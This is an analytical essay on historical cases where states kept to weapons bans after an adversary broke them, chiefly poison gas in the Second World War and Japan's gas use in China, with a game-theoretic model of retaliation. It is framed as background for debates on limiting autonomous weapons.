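# Historical cases where military restraint survived an adversary's defection, and what they suggest for autonomous AI systems

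## What counts as restraint surviving a defection

Since the nineteenth century, governments have agreed to give up certain weapons in war, including poison gas, expanding bullets, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Suppose two countries have promised not to use gas, and one fires gas shells at the other's trenches. The attacked country also has gas shells, and its government must decide whether to keep following a rule that no longer protects its soldiers.

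Armed forces have sometimes continued to avoid a weapon after an adversary stopped doing so. Their reasons are relevant to governments' current discussions about limiting autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. An obvious objection to such limits is that no country could safely keep them if a rival ignored them.

Treaties differ on whether a state must keep a rule after its enemy breaks it. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans gas, the parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". Zanders (2026), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads this as a contract under which a party may reply with gas if its opponent uses gas, and no party owes anything to a state that never joined. Several governments stated this in written reservations when they ratified. Keeping a rule because the other side keeps it, and only for as long as it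 does, is reciprocity. Under the treaties of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical weapons, by contrast, each party separately commits "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, so the duty continues whatever an enemy does. Most parties to the 1925 Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations to avoid contradicting these later treaties. The modern position for humanitarian law in general, according to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is that "there is no reciprocity in respect for treaties."

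Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onward and concluded that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on its success. They argue that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in wartime, though they also allow for "internal norms of appropriateness". If fear were the only cause, restraint should end once the enemy has used the weapon, unless that enemy could still do something worse. Cases in which restraint outlasted a defection are therefore the best place to look for other causes.

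### The test

Restraint means not using, or not acquiring, a weapon that a state could have and could expect some benefit from. Defection means an adversary's breaking, leaving or never accepting the rule that the restrained state keeps. Restraint survives a defection if the state goes on abstaining after it knows of the defection and is able to answer in kind, which means with the same forbidden weapon. That gives four conditions:

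1. The state could have used the weapon, and had something to gain by it.
2. It knew of the defection.
3. It could have answered in kind.
4. It abstained all the same.

The condition about gain excludes the army that leaves a useless weapon in the depot. Such an army isn't holding back from anything.

It matters whether a government knew its enemy had broken the rule, because a government that believes its enemy is complying is practising ordinary reciprocity, even if that belief is wrong. Such knowledge can be hard to establish for gas, which a country can make in secret, and easier for a weapon that leaves traces on the battlefield or in the field hospital.

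A country can reply in kind only if it has the weapon ready to use. One with a large chemical industry could eventually produce gas, but it cannot reply to an attack next week unless it has already filled the shells, trained the crews and moved both within reach of the front. Victims without such means show no restraint by not replying. Scharre and Lamberth mention the Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad, who used gas against his own people without fear of retribution. His victims did not reply with gas because they had no means to do so.

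Abstention can be partial. Scharre and Lamberth point out that few agreements have had no violations, and that some held only for a period. A state may also spare one enemy and not another. By their account, Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. We therefore have to judge whether restraint survived between a particular pair of opponents over a particular period. Germany kept the rule against gas in its fighting with Britain, for example, but not in the war as a whole.

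### Four weapons and their rules

Poison gas injures the lungs, the skin or the nervous system, and even the threat of it forces troops to wear masks that make it harder to breathe, see and aim. The Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925 and in force since February 1928, bans the use of gas in war but does not prohibit making or storing it.

An expanding bullet flattens or opens as it enters the body, which widens the wound. The Hague Declaration of 1899 forbids them in wars between its parties and was aimed at the dum-dum bullet, named after the arsenal near Calcutta that first made it, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets, 1899*. Britain joined only in August 1907, as the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907) records.

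Blinding lasers damage the retina, and the Federation of American Scientists explains that even a low-power beam can destroy the part responsible for fine detail if a person looks directly into it. Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. States adopted the protocol in October 1995, and it has been in force since July 1998. The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, and it is also the forum for talks on autonomous weapons.

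An anti-personnel mine remains in place until a person sets it off, and that person may be a farmer years after the war. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of these mines, and 122 countries signed it in its first two days, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Mines and explosive remnants of war still killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links that toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

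Three of the four rules, the bans on gas, expanding bullets and blinding lasers, appear in Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. For landmines, the list includes only duties to limit their indiscriminate effects, record where they are laid, and clear them or make them harmless afterwards. A country outside the Ottawa Convention that lays mines with those precautions therefore breaks no rule that binds it. Its neighbours inside the convention still face an opponent armed with mines, so the definition of defection has to include never accepting the rule.

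### Five kinds of defection

Restraint is hardest to maintain when an adversary has used the weapon against a state's own forces. The state then has casualties, a public that wants revenge, and commanders who can point to a growing military disadvantage. Under a reciprocal treaty, it may also legally reply in kind. Even an unintended attack can end restraint. Scharre and Lamberth write that Hitler held back from bombing British cities early in the Second World War for fear of a reply in kind, and that Britain replied after German bombers hit central London by mistake.

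When an adversary uses the weapon against an ally or a third party, a government learns the same thing but is under much less pressure to respond. Its own soldiers are unhurt, and it can protest, threaten or wait. What the law then permits depends on who the victim is. The usual reservation to the Geneva Protocol released a state from its duty towards any country whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to comply, even if the released state was not the one attacked. But the Protocol did not protect people without a recognised state, such as the inhabitants of a colony, or countries that had not joined, so using gas against them did not formally breach it. A government that abstains after an attack on an ally or a third party has passed a real test of restraint, though a milder one than if the gas had been used on its own troops.

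Preparing to use a weapon without using it is hard to classify as a defection. The Ottawa Convention bans stockpiling, but the Geneva Protocol allows it, and a state that stockpiles gas may be planning an attack or trying to deter one. Under the Protocol, preparation is a defection only in the loose sense that it signals readiness to break the rule. An adversary can respond in kind by making its own preparations, which leaves the ban on use intact and may even strengthen it. If two enemies both stockpiled gas and neither used it, that is therefore only weak evidence that either would have held back after a gas attack.

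Some conduct falls just outside a rule's wording. The Hague conference of 1899 also produced a declaration against gas, but it covered only projectiles whose object was to spread it. In the First World War Germany released gas from canisters, which the text allowed but the spirit hardly did, and both sides were soon using gas. Protocol IV similarly leaves laser "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily, lawful. Such conduct is evidence about a rule's wording at least as much as about anyone's willingness to keep it, because the other side can do the same and still claim to comply. A limit as plain as "no gas" leaves less room for this. Bargaining theorists call such a limit a focal point because it is simple and conspicuous enough for enemies to converge on it without negotiating.

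A state that stays outside a treaty, or leaves it, puts the slowest pressure on other states' restraint. doc.surf's *Ottawa Treaty* lists the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan as states that never joined the Ottawa Convention. According to *Primary Documents*, an archived history page, neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Geneva Protocol before the Second World War. The drafters of older rules expected trouble from outsiders and planned for it. The 1899 declaration on bullets, for example, stops binding anyone in a war between its parties once a non-party joins either side. An outsider that never uses the weapon puts little strain on its neighbours' restraint, but one that uses it in a war next door can wear that restraint down over years without breaking a promise.

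Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, have now left the Ottawa Convention, with Poland's departure taking effect in February 2026. Finland plans to acquire one million mines (Overton, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026), so restraint can end with a decision to acquire mines, before any are laid. Each departure is both a collapse of restraint in the country that left and a defection from the point of view of those that stayed. Ukraine stayed in the convention but announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" its obligations. *States Parties Affirm*, from Norwegian People's Aid, reports that the other parties rejected this on the ground that the convention applies at all times, including during armed conflict.

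### Five possible mechanisms

Why would a state that meets the first three conditions of the test also meet the fourth? The candidates are these:

- Fear of retaliation: the enemy could answer, or could do worse than it has done so far.
- Stigma: the people who decide share a judgement that using the weapon is disgraceful in itself, whatever it would gain. The strongest form is a taboo.
- Entrenched convention: equipment, training and law have grown up around the rule, and they keep it in place even where the first reason for it has weakened.
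- Low marginal utility: the weapon adds little to the results the force could get with the permitted weapons it already has.
- Unconditional promise: the state has accepted a treaty duty that holds whatever its enemy does.

Most real abstentions fit several of these at once. A general might avoid using gas because he thinks it is vile, doubts it would help and expects retaliation, but the archive may record only the reason he found easiest to say aloud. Low marginal utility also complicates the test itself, because the less useful a weapon would be, the less its non-use counts as restraint.

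### Two ways to misread the record

Compliance with a rule is weak evidence that the rule is robust if nobody has tested it. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets*, found that states had widely adhered to the declaration and that, to their knowledge, nobody had proven any of the alleged violations. Armies may have wanted expanding bullets and held back for a century, or they may hardly have wanted them, in which case the record mostly reflects low demand. The doubt is stronger for blinding lasers. States banned them before anyone had used them on a battlefield, as the encyclopedia article *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* notes, so at the time of the ban no army had yet needed to decide whether to hold back after such a weapon blinded its soldiers.

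The mine ban shows how quickly a judgment of success can become outdated. In October 2022 Scharre and Lamberth counted it among the complete bans that had "largely been successful". That was fair given the record at the time, but less than four years later five parties had withdrawn from the treaty.

The other mistake is to choose only cases in which restraint survived. Suppose an enemy broke ten weapons rules, and restraint survived in four of those cases. If the officers in charge thought the weapon disgraceful in all ten, their disgust doesn't explain why restraint survived in some cases and failed in others. A researcher who looked only at the four survivals would find disgust in each and could mistake it for the cause.

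Scharre and Lamberth avoid the worst of this by studying failures alongside successes, including the attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. They find that bans on a whole weapon have mostly done better than rules that allowed it against some targets and not others, which they could not have learned from the successes alone. Their list still leans towards attempts that left a document. Quiet abstention is harder to find, though they do cite the US and Soviet decisions not to pursue neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons.

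Gas, expanding bullets, blinding lasers and mines are also a selected group, so counting them can't show how often restraint survives. They are more useful for studying why it survives or fails, particularly when both outcomes occurred with the same weapon. Germany and the Western Allies used gas widely against each other on the battlefield in the First World War, but not in the Second. Five countries bordering Russia have left the mine ban, while Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in.

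## Fear of retaliation: gas between Germany and the Allies

By the end of the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all held poison gas, but none had used it against another on any significant scale. The usual explanation is that each feared retaliation. A simple game-theoretic model of restraint rests on this fear and predicts what should happen once one side breaks the rule.

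### The arithmetic of answering in kind

Imagine two enemies who each decide, month after month, whether to use gas. For either side, a month can go in four ways:

| Payoff | What happens that month | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | It uses gas and the enemy does not | 5 |
| R (reward) | Neither side uses gas | 3 |
| P (punishment) | Both sides use gas | 1 |
| S (sucker's payoff) | The enemy uses gas and it does not | 0 |

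The values are illustrative, but their order, T > R > P > S, makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the war lasted a single month, each side would do better by using gas whatever the enemy did, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both would then use it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining.

A longer war gives the enemy time to retaliate. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to next month compared with this one. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) also interprets it as the probability that the contest continues.

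Suppose both sides follow the strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: abstain until the enemy uses gas, then use gas for the rest of the war. A side that keeps abstaining gets R every month, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). A side that breaks the rule gets T once and P in every later month, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Abstaining is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

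Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the values in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so restraint holds if the war has at least an even chance of lasting another month. If gas adds little to what ordinary weapons achieve, and T is only 3.4, the threshold falls to 0.4/2.4, or about 0.17. It also falls if retaliation is more severe. With T back at 5 and P at −5 (and S lower still), it is 2/10, or 0.2. Restraint can therefore result from either a weak weapon or severe retaliation, and we can't tell which from the fact that nobody used gas.

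Each side has to meet the condition separately, and neither may know how much the other cares about the future, a problem Maor (2010) examines in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*. Wars also end. If both sides know which month will be the last, the standard argument is that neither has a reason to hold back in that month, so neither has one in the month before, and so on back to the start. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a different kind of equilibrium, in which the payoffs above support restraint in any contest of three or more rounds. Still, a government that expects to be gone next month has little reason to fear retaliation then.

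In this model, each side refrains from using gas because the other would retaliate with it. Under grim trigger, a side attacked with gas uses it for the rest of the war. Under tit for tat, a more forgiving strategy, each side copies the enemy's last move, so the side that was attacked uses gas the next month and stops only after the enemy stops. If a state knows of a defection and could answer it but continues to abstain, it isn't following a strategy of answering in kind, and its restraint needs another explanation.

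### A promise not to go first

The law on gas had much the same structure. France attached a reservation when it ratified the Geneva Protocol in May 1926, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The Soviet Union did the same in 1928 and Britain in 1930, according to a list of parties reproduced by ProCon. NTI says such reservations turned the Protocol into a no-first-use agreement. The Protocol had no way to check compliance.

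Britain and Germany both reaffirmed the Protocol in September 1939. Hitler had told the Reichstag on the first day of the war that "whoever fights with poison gas will be fought with poison gas." *The Rise of CB Weapons*, a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1971), concluded that each of the main powers suspected its enemies of being ready to start a gas war, when none of them was. Germany had the largest stock of gas, but it kept much of it in bulk instead of in shells and bombs, and its army had too little protective equipment to begin a gas war in Poland or France.

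Those suspicions drove production. By the end of the war the United States had made about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, Germany perhaps 70,000 and Britain about 35,000, though estimates for Germany vary widely. Governments also tried to avoid giving the enemy an excuse to use gas. Germany kept its chemical weapons inside its own borders so that a desperate field commander couldn't use them without permission, even though this would have delayed retaliation. In January 1941 Churchill told his chiefs of staff to avoid any fuss about gas precautions in the newspapers or on the BBC, in case Germany took it as a sign that Britain was about to attack.

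### British plans and British threats

Britain came close to planning to use gas first, despite its promise not to. On 15 June 1940, just after the evacuation from Dunkirk, the head of the army, Sir John Dill, proposed spraying gas on German troops as they landed on British beaches, whether or not Germany had already used it. According to the Scottish newspaper The Herald, which drew on once-secret files, the Director of Home Defence objected that Britain would lose the moral advantage of keeping its pledges in exchange for "a minor tactical surprise", and he feared retaliation against a crowded island. Major General Henderson, on Dill's own staff, wrote that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won."

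This one exchange included a moral objection, doubt about the weapon's value and fear of retaliation. Churchill nevertheless sided with Dill. On 30 June he wrote that Britain had "no need to wait for the enemy to adopt such methods", and he ordered faster production.

By late September he was writing, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply." Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes the sentence, which concerned attacks on German civilians, so it doesn't prove that he had given up first use against an invasion. The same paper lists targets for a reply during an invasion, beginning with troops on the landing beaches, then ports and airfields. Scharre and Lamberth write instead that Britain intended to use gas on enemy-occupied ports and thought explosives better for the beaches. For attacks on German civilians, the Air Staff envisaged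 gas bombs as about a quarter of the bomb load, with the Ruhr as a likely target.

SIPRI thought Britain would probably have used gas first if German troops had gained a foothold there. Germany had about four times as many bombers to retaliate with, but Britain had made enough gas masks for its whole population, and a German gas attack on civilians might have brought the United States into the war. In the model, an invasion would have made T very large, and Britain kept its promise in 1940 because Germany never invaded.

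In 1942 Churchill extended the threat of retaliation to protect the Soviet Union. After corresponding with Stalin in March about signs that Germany might use gas on the Eastern Front, he announced in May that Britain would treat an unprovoked gas attack on Russia "exactly as if it were used against ourselves", and would retaliate with gas from the air against military targets throughout Germany. A correspondent, John Tinker, urged him to reply with explosives instead, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1942). The following April, after hearing a rumour from Spain that Germany planned to use gas, Churchill telegraphed Stalin and offered to repeat the warning (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Britain repeated it that month, and Roosevelt gave a similar guarantee in June.

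After that, Germany risked gas attacks on its own territory if it fired gas shells in Russia. Britain had prepared to carry out the threat. In a EuropeNow review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book *Holding Their Breath*, the historian Richard Overy describes Royal Air Force plans from 1943–44 to smother German cities with gas at the first sign of German use.

### Why Germany held back

Gas was poorly suited to Germany's needs while its army was advancing. Hermann Ochsner, the general who commanded Germany's chemical troops, wrote after the war that gas would have slowed the armoured thrusts into Russia and strained supply lines that were already close to breaking. SIPRI relies heavily on his account but warns that it is one man's view, though he wrote it for a restricted US Army study rather than the public.

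Germany's temptation to use gas grew once it was on the defensive, and was greatest in Normandy in June 1944. Troops coming off landing craft were packed together and could not manoeuvre. The American general Omar Bradley believed that "even a light sprinkling of persistent gas" would have made his men lose their foothold on Omaha Beach. Ochsner also thought gas had a good chance of succeeding there and saw no technical obstacle to using it.

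The Allies planned to answer any German use of gas on the beaches with two raids on German cities within 48 hours, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas. Germany had lost control of the air, and even in 1945 some 25 million of its people had no gas mask. Its army depended on horses, and it had too few masks for them as well. SIPRI's judgement that fear of retaliation deterred Germany is convincing in this case, because Germany had both a strong reason to use gas and a stock of it.

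Germany's fear of retaliation rested partly on a mistaken belief that the Allies had nerve agents. German chemists had developed the nerve agents tabun and sarin, which are far deadlier than mustard gas, and the Allies had nothing like them. But when American publications stopped discussing certain work on insecticides, German experts concluded that the United States had discovered nerve agents too. The Americans were in fact hiding the development of DDT. The experts also suspected the Soviet Union because it had a long-established school of organophosphorus chemistry, the field to which nerve agents belong. The Allies had no confirmed intelligence of the German nerve agents until they captured tabun weapons in April 1945.

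The last months of the war are harder to explain with the model. A regime facing destruction has little future to protect, and some German leaders reasoned that way. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann pressed for the use of gas in the autumn of 1944. In his memoirs he added that Hitler hinted at using it against the advancing Soviet troops and dropped the subject when nobody at the meeting voiced agreement. Speer claimed to have diverted raw materials from the gas factories. He was on trial when he first told this story, so he had a strong reason to present himself as a restraining influence.

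Hitler's position is uncertain. British mustard gas injured him in October 1918 and, according to several accounts, left him with a lasting aversion to it. Some writers think he refused to use gas throughout the war, while others think he authorised it at the very end. By then, shortages of chemicals and shell casings, and Allied control of the air, had also made a large gas attack much harder to mount.

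Hitler's regime murdered prisoners with gas on a vast scale, whatever he felt about using it on the battlefield. In the camps the killers used carbon monoxide from engine exhausts and Zyklon B, an insecticide containing hydrogen cyanide. This was genocide of captives, not warfare between armies, so it doesn't count as a defection here. But it does show that no general scruple about killing people with gas restrained Germany's leaders. Lewis (2013), in *Churchill and Gas*, goes further, writing that the Nazis gassed the Jews "because their victims could not hit back." The victims' helplessness removed an obstacle to the killing, but it doesn't explain why the regime wanted to kill them.

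### Churchill asks again

On 6 July 1944 Churchill asked his staff whether Britain should use gas first. V-1 flying bombs were falling on London, and he feared that the Allied armies might remain penned into a small part of Normandy. In a minute to General Ismay, his military adviser, he wrote that he would use gas only if it were a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed moral objections as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts, and asked for "a cold-blooded calculation". He thought Britain could drop 20 tons for every ton that Germany dropped in return.

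According to The Herald, the staff's report on Churchill's request listed some 60 German cities, and his scientific adviser Lord Cherwell calculated that the air force had enough mustard gas to contaminate about 900 square miles. But the staff advised against using gas because they did not believe that starting a gas war would decisively affect the war's result or length. Churchill gave way on 29 July, grumbling that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time."

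Lewis, a British member of parliament who has written a study of wartime military planning, credits the military alone with stopping Churchill, because the staff's report reached its conclusion entirely on military grounds. That shows how the staff argued, but Churchill had told them to leave morality out, so its absence is poor evidence of their private views.

The reply is evidence that fear of retaliation was not the only reason for restraint. Churchill expected Britain to have a huge advantage in any exchange of gas attacks, but his advisers still saw too little to gain. Rear-Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, who helped to plan policy in 1943, later recalled that the planners had made a similar judgement that year. They thought that gas would add nothing decisive to the bombing of Germany, while German gas on the Normandy beaches could be decisive against the Allies.

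### Fear, unreadiness and dislike

Historians have long used the war as a test of deterrence, as in *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (Moon, 1984). SIPRI found that fear of escalating retaliation was the main constraint on the Allies for most of the war, and on Germany once it had lost control of the air. It also concluded that, with a few exceptions, "there was little for it to constrain", because most commanders had no strong wish to use gas.

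The history blog ACOUP takes this argument furthest in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, which contends that gas is a poor weapon for an army that relies on movement. A cheap mask protects a soldier against much of it, but nothing he can wear will stop a large bomb. Contaminated ground also hinders the attacker's own advance. On this view, Stalin would hardly have worried about escalation when German troops were just outside Moscow, so he must have held back gas because he thought it useless.

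Colonel V. V. Pozdnyakov, a Soviet chemical officer who served at the front until the Germans captured him in 1942, gave different reasons. He wrote that the Red Army had lost its forward stores of gas and much of its protective equipment, and that its training had deteriorated. His main reason was that a German reply would have caused even greater disorder. The Normandy landings are also a problem for the blog's argument, because an army cannot move freely while it is coming ashore.

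In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro traces restraint to military culture, meaning an organisation's settled beliefs about how to fight. An army that regards gas as foreign to its way of fighting won't train for it, keep stocks near the front or press politicians for permission to use it. The German army fits this description quite well. It gave junior commanders an objective and let them decide how to reach it, while gas needed central planning so that one unit's cloud didn't drift onto the next. A civilian expert in the German programme recalled that most generals did not understand chemical warfare and made no effort to.

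This dislike was more professional than moral. In a later chapter, *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Legro (2000) writes that Germany's army and chemists "had no qualms" about adding gas to the arsenal. He points to agents that were not ready for delivery, early victories with ordinary weapons and a growing shortage of raw materials as reasons for German restraint. Fear of Allied retaliation, he adds, also significantly influenced the armed forces.

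Dislike of gas and fear of retaliation restrained armies at different stages. An army's indifference to gas in peacetime left it with small stocks and untrained troops when war came, so most proposals to use gas did not get far. Fear mattered on the rarer occasions when a country with a usable stock saw a real advantage in using it, as Germany could have in Normandy. Neither is a reason to hold back after a serious gas attack. An army that dislikes gas may change its mind once the enemy has shown that it works.

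The rule against gas also helped because it was a focal point, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated with gas. Enemies who tried to permit some gas would have to agree on how much, where and against whom, which they could hardly do in the middle of a war, while "no gas" left no such details to settle. Dill's plan to use gas on home beaches and Hitler's speculation that the West might tolerate gas in the East both involved partial limits, so each depended on the enemy noticing and accepting the exception.

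The belligerents mostly stayed well clear of the line. Both sides in France had irritant shells that worked against tanks, but neither fired them. American forces there were willing to use irritant grenades on French civilians but not on German soldiers. Early in the German invasion, the Soviet command reportedly forbade its chemical units to lay even smoke screens, in case Germany claimed they were gas. A focal point like this shows enemies where to stop but gives them no motive to do so. Scharre and Lamberth therefore call the 1925 treaty helpful for coordination but "not the decisive factor".

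### Did anyone defect?

In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari damaged an Allied ship carrying mustard gas, and the gas escaped. According to the EuropeNow review, the Allies went to great lengths to hide what had happened. The disaster was not a defection, since nobody had used gas as a weapon, but Germany could have learned of the cargo, concluded that the Allies were about to start a gas war and struck first. Stocks that the Allies had moved forward to deter Germany could therefore have provoked a German attack.

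A few incidents may have been real defections. In September 1939 German engineers clearing a bridge at Jasło in Poland set off charges that sprayed them with mustard gas. The German government reported fourteen casualties and accused Britain of supplying the gas. Ochsner flew there with two colleagues, saw the injured men and had the chemical analysed. He concluded that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack and that the gas came from training supplies. His testimony is fairly good evidence, partly because it weakens his own government's propaganda.

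Germany knew what had happened at Jasło and had gas of its own, but did not retaliate with it. It was already winning quickly, and gas would have slowed it down. Jasło therefore does not meet the condition that the restrained state must have something to gain from using gas.

The evidence against Germany is less clear. A newspaper correspondent and the Polish government in exile alleged that German aircraft had dropped mustard gas on Warsaw. In May 1942 German military authorities reportedly admitted, without giving details, that they had used gas by mistake once in Poland and once in Crimea. The Soviet news agency TASS had reported German chemical mortar bombs on 7 May. According to a Soviet account, German forces in Crimea also sealed soldiers and civilians inside quarries near Kerch and pumped in gas, and investigators later found more than 3,000 bodies in five mass graves. Ochsner wrote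 that orders specifically prohibited such attacks. SIPRI reports both versions without deciding between them.

If the Soviet account is right, Kerch is the strongest candidate in Europe for restraint that survived a defection. Soviet troops were among the victims and the Soviet Union had gas, but neither it nor Britain, which had made its pledge that same month, retaliated with gas. Fear can still explain this, because Germany could have gone on to do far worse than a local atrocity. It is unclear how well the Red Army could have retaliated in 1942, or what London knew. The EuropeNow review notes that the Western Allies wanted firm evidence that gas was an approved enemy tactic before they would retaliate.

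The record between Germany and the Allies mainly shows mutual restraint that was hardly tested. The limited evidence about a larger breach suggests that restraint would have collapsed. In October 1943 a British raid on Kassel killed more than 5,000 people, most of them by suffocation and carbon monoxide in the fires. The bodies had turned such strange colours that German authorities at first thought Britain had dropped gas, and they began preparing to retaliate. They stopped after German doctors carried out post-mortems and found that Britain had not used gas.

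## Stigma: American restraint after Japan used gas in China

Japanese troops used poison gas in China from 1937 until at least late 1944. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt warned that if Japan continued, the United States would respond as though Japan had gassed Americans. Japan continued, but the United States never used gas. Fear of retaliation explains this restraint less easily than it explains the stand-off in Europe, because the United States was the only major power with little to fear from a direct gas attack in return. Perhaps American leaders held back because they thought gas was disgraceful.

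### What stigma is, and how gas acquired it

Stigma is the shared judgement that using a weapon is disgraceful, whatever it would gain. It should outlast other motives for restraint. Fear of retaliation fades if the enemy loses its stocks, professional dislike fades if the weapon improves, and legal duty ends if the treaty stops applying, but someone who thinks gas is disgraceful would still refuse to use it. If only the president holds that judgement, it is a personal aversion, and the next president may not share it.

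Legal duty is an unlikely explanation for American restraint, since neither Japan nor the United States had ratified the Geneva Protocol. The US Army's 1940 manual on the law of land warfare emphasised that no treaty restricted the country's use of gas. The State Department had nevertheless held since 1927 that the United States had a moral obligation not to start a gas war.

Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, attributes much of the stigma against gas to chance. The Hague ban of 1899 came before anyone had developed gas shells, so gas was already suspect when armies first used it on a large scale. The American delegation rejected the ban, but one delegate noticed a tendency to "attach odium" to that position. During the First World War, people who called gas cruel rarely compared its effects with those of high explosive. Price also links the taboo to the idea of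 a family of civilised nations, in which using gas marked a country as uncivilised.

Abstention, whatever its cause, then strengthened the stigma. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, someone remarked that gas must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used it. According to Price, nobody in the room knew why he had not used it.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition on behaviour that a society considers dangerous. She distinguishes the taboo, which is the belief that using the weapon is wrong, from the record of non-use, which that belief may help to explain.

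Much of the evidence for such a belief also fits caution. A leader who merely fears a gas war will abstain, and he has good reason to call gas odious in public, because that makes it more embarrassing for the enemy to use it first. SIPRI thought that the leaders who made wartime declarations against gas were clearly trying to restrain their enemies. Better evidence would be a government refusing gas when using it was safe and likely to bring a real advantage, or officials refusing even to discuss it.

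### Gas in China and Ethiopia

Japan began making gas in secret in 1929 on Okunoshima, an island near Hiroshima. In October 1937, three months into the full-scale war with China, the Japanese army set up a laboratory in Shanghai to find out how well the Chinese could protect themselves against gas. The Chinese had almost no protection, and some made masks by wrapping powdered charcoal in cloth.

Many Japanese field commanders were reluctant to use gas at first. Wakabayashi, in *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, writes that they considered it demeaning and worried that their troops would come to depend on it. Their reluctance looks at least partly like stigma, and it lasted only a few months. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance had become so stubborn that Japanese units were using gas routinely.

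The most common agent was an irritant smoke that caused sneezing and vomiting. For one attack in July 1938, the Japanese army collected some 18,000 smoke candles. By its own account, it lit 6,000 to 7,000 of them along five kilometres of front and advanced about three kilometres behind the cloud. Often the smoke disabled Chinese soldiers just long enough for Japanese infantry to bayonet or shoot them dead. After the war, Japanese officers told American interrogators that they had used only irritants. They did not consider these poison gas because, they said, irritants neither killed nor caused lasting injury. But a captured Japanese training document describes Chinese soldiers bleeding from the nose and mouth and dying of asphyxiation after breathing the smoke.

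The army used deadlier agents too. A directive of 13 May 1939 told field units to employ "special material yellow", a code name for mustard gas or the similar blister agent lewisite, and to study its value in operations. In October 1941, at Ichang on the Yangtze, Japanese troops who were close to defeat shelled and bombed the attacking Chinese with a mixture of the two. The Chinese, who wore straw sandals or went barefoot, reported 1,600 gas casualties, including 600 deaths.

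Nobody knows how often Japan used gas in all. The published totals differ widely:

| Who counted | Period | Uses of gas | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Before 1939 | 889 | No total |
| Chinese military spokesmen | July 1937 to late 1941 | 876 | No total |
| Nationalist figures of 1946 | The war with Japan | 1,312 | 36,968 |
| Chi Hsüeh-jen (1991) | 1937 to 1945 | 2,091 | About 80,000 |

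Japan's breach was large and lasting even by the lowest total. The two earliest totals can't both be right, because the smaller one covers the longer period. Wakabayashi explains the gap between the later ones in *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. The Nationalists counted almost only attacks on regular troops, mostly their own. Chi, whose history the People's Liberation Army published, added evidence from army telegrams and Japanese prisoners, and included 423 attacks, with more than 33,000 casualties, in campaigns against Communist guerrillas. China was then pressing Japan to remove some two million abandoned gas shells and canisters, so the higher total was politically useful. But Awaya Kentaro, a leading Japanese authority, found that Chi's account agreed with Imperial Army records on many points. Chi could identify the type of gas in 671 cases, 125 of which involved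 mustard or another lethal agent.

Italy had already used gas on an enemy that had no gas masks. Its aircraft dropped tear gas on Ethiopian troops in December 1935, then mustard-gas bombs, which soldiers soon learned to avoid. From January 1936 the aircraft sprayed mustard gas over wide areas, and by March several ambulance units were treating a hundred or more cases a day. SIPRI concluded that gas probably shortened the war without changing its outcome.

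Unlike Japan, Italy was a party to the Geneva Protocol. It first denied using gas in Ethiopia, then argued at the League of Nations that the Protocol permitted gas as a reprisal for other illegal acts. Ethiopia had no gas, so its abstention was not restraint. Neither the treaty nor stigma protected people who could not retaliate with gas. Italy's denial suggests that it expected other countries to disapprove, so stigma may affect what a government admits before it affects how its army fights.

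### One policy for China, another for the West

Japan treated opponents differently depending on whether they could retaliate. In July 1940 Emperor Hirohito approved a request to let the army in southern China use gas. A year later, when Japanese troops entered southern French Indochina, the army chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, expressly prohibited its use. Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), an extract from a history of the period, attributes the difference to fear of Western retaliation.

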